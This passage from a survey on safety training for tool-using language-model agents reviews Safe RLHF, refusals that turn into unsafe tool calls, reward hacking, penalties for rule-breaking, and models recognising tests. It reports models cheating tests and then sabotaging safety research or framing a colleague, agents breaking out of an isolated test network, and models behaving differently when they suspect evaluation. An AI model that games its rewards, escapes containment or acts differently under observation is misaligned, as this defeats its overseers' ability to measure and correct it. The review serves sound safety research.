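In the main example, a model given a request in Chinese often picks the right tool but fills in a field in Chinese where the software expects English. GPT-5's error rate rises from 13.5% on English requests to 28.5% on Chinese ones, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rises from 5.5% to 46.5%.

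*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models with 22 kinds of disturbance based on documented faults. Typing errors and paraphrases lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, while adding confusing tools typically lowered it by 10 to 20. Accuracy fell by an average of about 30 points when the first tool call failed and about 40 when tool names and descriptions were misleading. Larger models were not reliably more robust.

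Domain randomization helped here too. Zhou and colleagues retrained a small model on disturbed versions of its tasks. Misleading descriptions then lowered its score by 33.1 points, down from 45.0. Failed calls lowered it by 23.1 points, down from 31.5, even though the training data contained no failed calls, apparently because the model gave up less often. The benchmark measures correct calls, not harm, and persistence can be unsafe. For example, an agent that repeats a bank transfer after a timeout may send the money twice.

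The mapping is least exact for rewards. Liu, Chen and colleagues use the term for running costs and delays rather than penalties for harm. In the benchmark, the agent reads prices and response times in the tool descriptions, so the disturbance changes what the agent observes but not the reward used to train it.

Transitions also differ from those in a robot simulator, which approximates physics, because a copied repository can run exactly the same code as the original. But the copy lacks the original's surroundings, such as customers and their records. A command that deletes a database may return the same message in both places, but it harms people only in the original.

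A software agent's test environment runs on real computers that may be connected to others, so the agent may be able to act outside the test, which a simulated robot cannot do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test meant to be isolated broke through its network restrictions and reached systems at the company Hugging Face. The incident shows that such isolation can fail, but it is not evidence that a penalty's design was to blame.

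### Safe RLHF

Researchers applied constrained reinforcement learning to chatbots before tool-using agents became common. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. People must express their judgments of both usefulness and safety in a single preference, but the two conflict when somebody asks for dangerous instructions.

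Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two judgements. Their annotators ranked answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. From these data the team trained a reward model R for helpfulness and a *cost model* C, whose output should be positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. For a prompt x and an answer y, training solves

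$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0,$$

where d is a safety margin. A Lagrange multiplier joins the two models during training.

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint to apply to each answer, then relaxed it to apply to the average because the stricter version was hard to train. As in robotics, good cases can therefore offset bad ones. If nine answers have a cost of −2 and one has a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, which satisfies the limit with d = 0 despite the harmful answer. With d = 1, the same answers would violate the limit.

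The team applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, and from the second round added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. On the evaluation prompts, human annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. They also found the final model more helpful, so it had not learned to refuse everything.

For comparison, the team trained models with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. Low weights favoured helpfulness at the expense of safety, and high weights did the reverse. GPT-4 judged even the models trained with the middle weights of 1 and 2 to be worse than the one trained with the adjustable multiplier. This is one of the few direct comparisons of a fixed penalty with a constraint, but it doesn't show why the constraint did better. A better fixed weight may lie between the values tested, or the advantage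 may come from changing the weight during training.

The cost model adds a source of error that robot simulations usually don't have. A simulator can compute exactly whether two simulated bodies touch, but the cost model only estimates what a person would call harmful. It classified 95.6% of test answers correctly in the first round and about 85% in the next two. A language model can satisfy the limit partly by finding answers whose harm the cost model misses.

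Later work has mostly changed how developers state or enforce the constraint. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the constraint to models that also take images. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes the successors HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, and SafeDPO, which solves the constrained problem by supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and weighs reward against cost while the model generates an answer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

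*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses unstable training, which matters because developers deploy a model's final version rather than an average over training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) aims to keep the model within its limits also during data collection.

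### From chat to tools

Dai and colleagues trained and tested their models on single answers in chat. A model that refuses a harmful request in words may still carry it out when it has tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same 384 harmful requests, with and without tools. A program checked the tool calls for forbidden actions, such as requesting protected patient data or skipping a required approval.

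| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call after a chat refusal | The same, with safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

The third column counts only requests that the model had refused in chat, so a low refusal rate does not inflate it. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the model called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

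The versions with tools also named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. But *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports more violations with tools even for identical prompts. The problem also occurs in frontier models. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six and found 219 cases in which a model refused in words but attempted a forbidden tool call, despite instructions that stressed safety.

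Gupta and colleagues looked for a cause inside the models and found a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented some of the unsafe calls, mostly because the model then called no tool. This makes the model safer but less useful, like a robot that stands still because the penalty for falling is very large.

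Chat training can carry over to tool use. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), researchers trained models to refuse in text, with no tool calls in the training data. Harmful tool use fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points in three models, with one training run each. The same recipe did not transfer cleanly to every model.

### Reward hacking in production training

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score without doing the intended task, as when a simulated robot slides along walls to reach its goal. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that language models that learn to do this can also misbehave much more widely. They trained models on coding environments with exploitable loopholes, and gave them information about the loopholes through hints in their instructions or synthetic documents in earlier training. Models that learned to cheat also sabotaged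 safety research and cooperated with malicious actors. Safety training on chat-like prompts then improved their behaviour in chat, but they still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently reproduced the link between cheating and wider misbehaviour. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by exiting before the tests ran or by copying the expected results into its program. Models that discovered these tricks ended up using them almost every time. They also became more likely to misbehave in unrelated scenarios, for example by framing a human colleague for a legal violation to expand their own role. Models trained on a version without loopholes did not become more likely to misbehave.

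In both studies, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehaviour. This technique, *inoculation prompting*, leaves the reward unchanged, and the model still learns to cheat. Jose and Stastny report that another team found no measurable benefit from the technique in the models that team tested.

This result has no obvious counterpart in robotics. Nothing suggests that a robot that learns to exploit simulated walls will also start to damage its motors. But a language model has already learned from human writing that cheating goes with other bad conduct, so training it to cheat can affect behaviour that the reward did not cover.

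The Anthropic result involves failures in both the reward and the training distribution. The reward was misspecified because it counted passing tests by any means as success, so the models learned to cheat. Closing the loopholes or penalising known tricks addresses that error. The distribution of prompts better explains the misbehaviour that remained after safety training, because chat-like prompts provided few opportunities to correct the models' behaviour in agentic tasks. Measuring a constraint on the same prompts would have missed the same misbehaviour.

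Safety training on agentic tasks appears to help. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 84% of the improvement from such training remained after further training for helpfulness alone. But the decisive experiment would compare equal amounts of chat-only, tool-only and mixed safety training on the same model, as *Before Retrieval Begins* recommends.

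### A fixed penalty in tool-using tasks

When training covers tool use, a simple penalty can work well. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a small language model in simulated workflows where breaking a stated rule earns more than any permitted course of action. For example, a rule may limit an agent's calls to an outside service, but the service accepts calls beyond that limit, and each one completes more work.

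With V_s the best reward for a run that breaks the rule and V_c the best for one that keeps it, a penalty λ for any violation makes the permitted run optimal exactly when

$$\lambda > V_s - V_c.$$

If the two rewards are 0.9 and 0.6, the penalty must exceed 0.3. Shen used λ = 1, which is enough if the training program detects every violation. If it detected only a quarter of them, the average penalty would be 0.25, and breaking the rule would again yield a higher reward than following it.

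Without a penalty, the agent learned to break rules even when only 25% of its training tasks rewarded this. On one task, 97.9% of its attempts ended in a profitable violation. Shen then tested agents on 32 new tasks in which the requirements for evidence and approval changed while the agent worked. Both an agent trained with the penalty on resource limits and one trained on the task reward alone completed all the work, but the first finished without a violation in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the second.

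The caution learned from the penalty therefore carried over to a different kind of rule. However, the new tasks were also simulated, were built by the same method and had explicit rules. On live systems, some rules are unwritten, and an agent may get no sign that it has broken one.

### When a model recognises a test

A robot's policy may respond to visual differences between a simulator and a real room, but a language model can also infer that somebody is testing it. If it then behaves differently, the test results can be wrong even when the simulated tools work exactly like the real ones. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 10% of real tasks but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate is 1%.

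*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model was shown transcripts from a set of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and coding sessions, and was asked up to five questions about where a transcript came from. The models were scored by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real transcript, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each closed-source family, the newest model scored highest.

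These scores measure how well models recognize a test when asked directly, so they do not show that a model considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer. Authorship was also a misleading clue, because the models judged real transcripts written by Claude to be more natural than those written by other models. Li and colleagues note that a model that recognizes a test might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

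Monitoring what models write about being tested is not enough to rule this out. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models whose internal activity distinguished tests from real use, yet more than 93.9% of their answers did not mention being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions testing in safety evaluations and in real use, and warns that a model may still be aware of a test it doesn't mention.

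More realistic test environments could make it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested, but Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) point out in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that some recognition may be unavoidable. Many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably do not yet give these models. A model that receives such a task could reasonably suspect a test, however accurate the simulated tools are.
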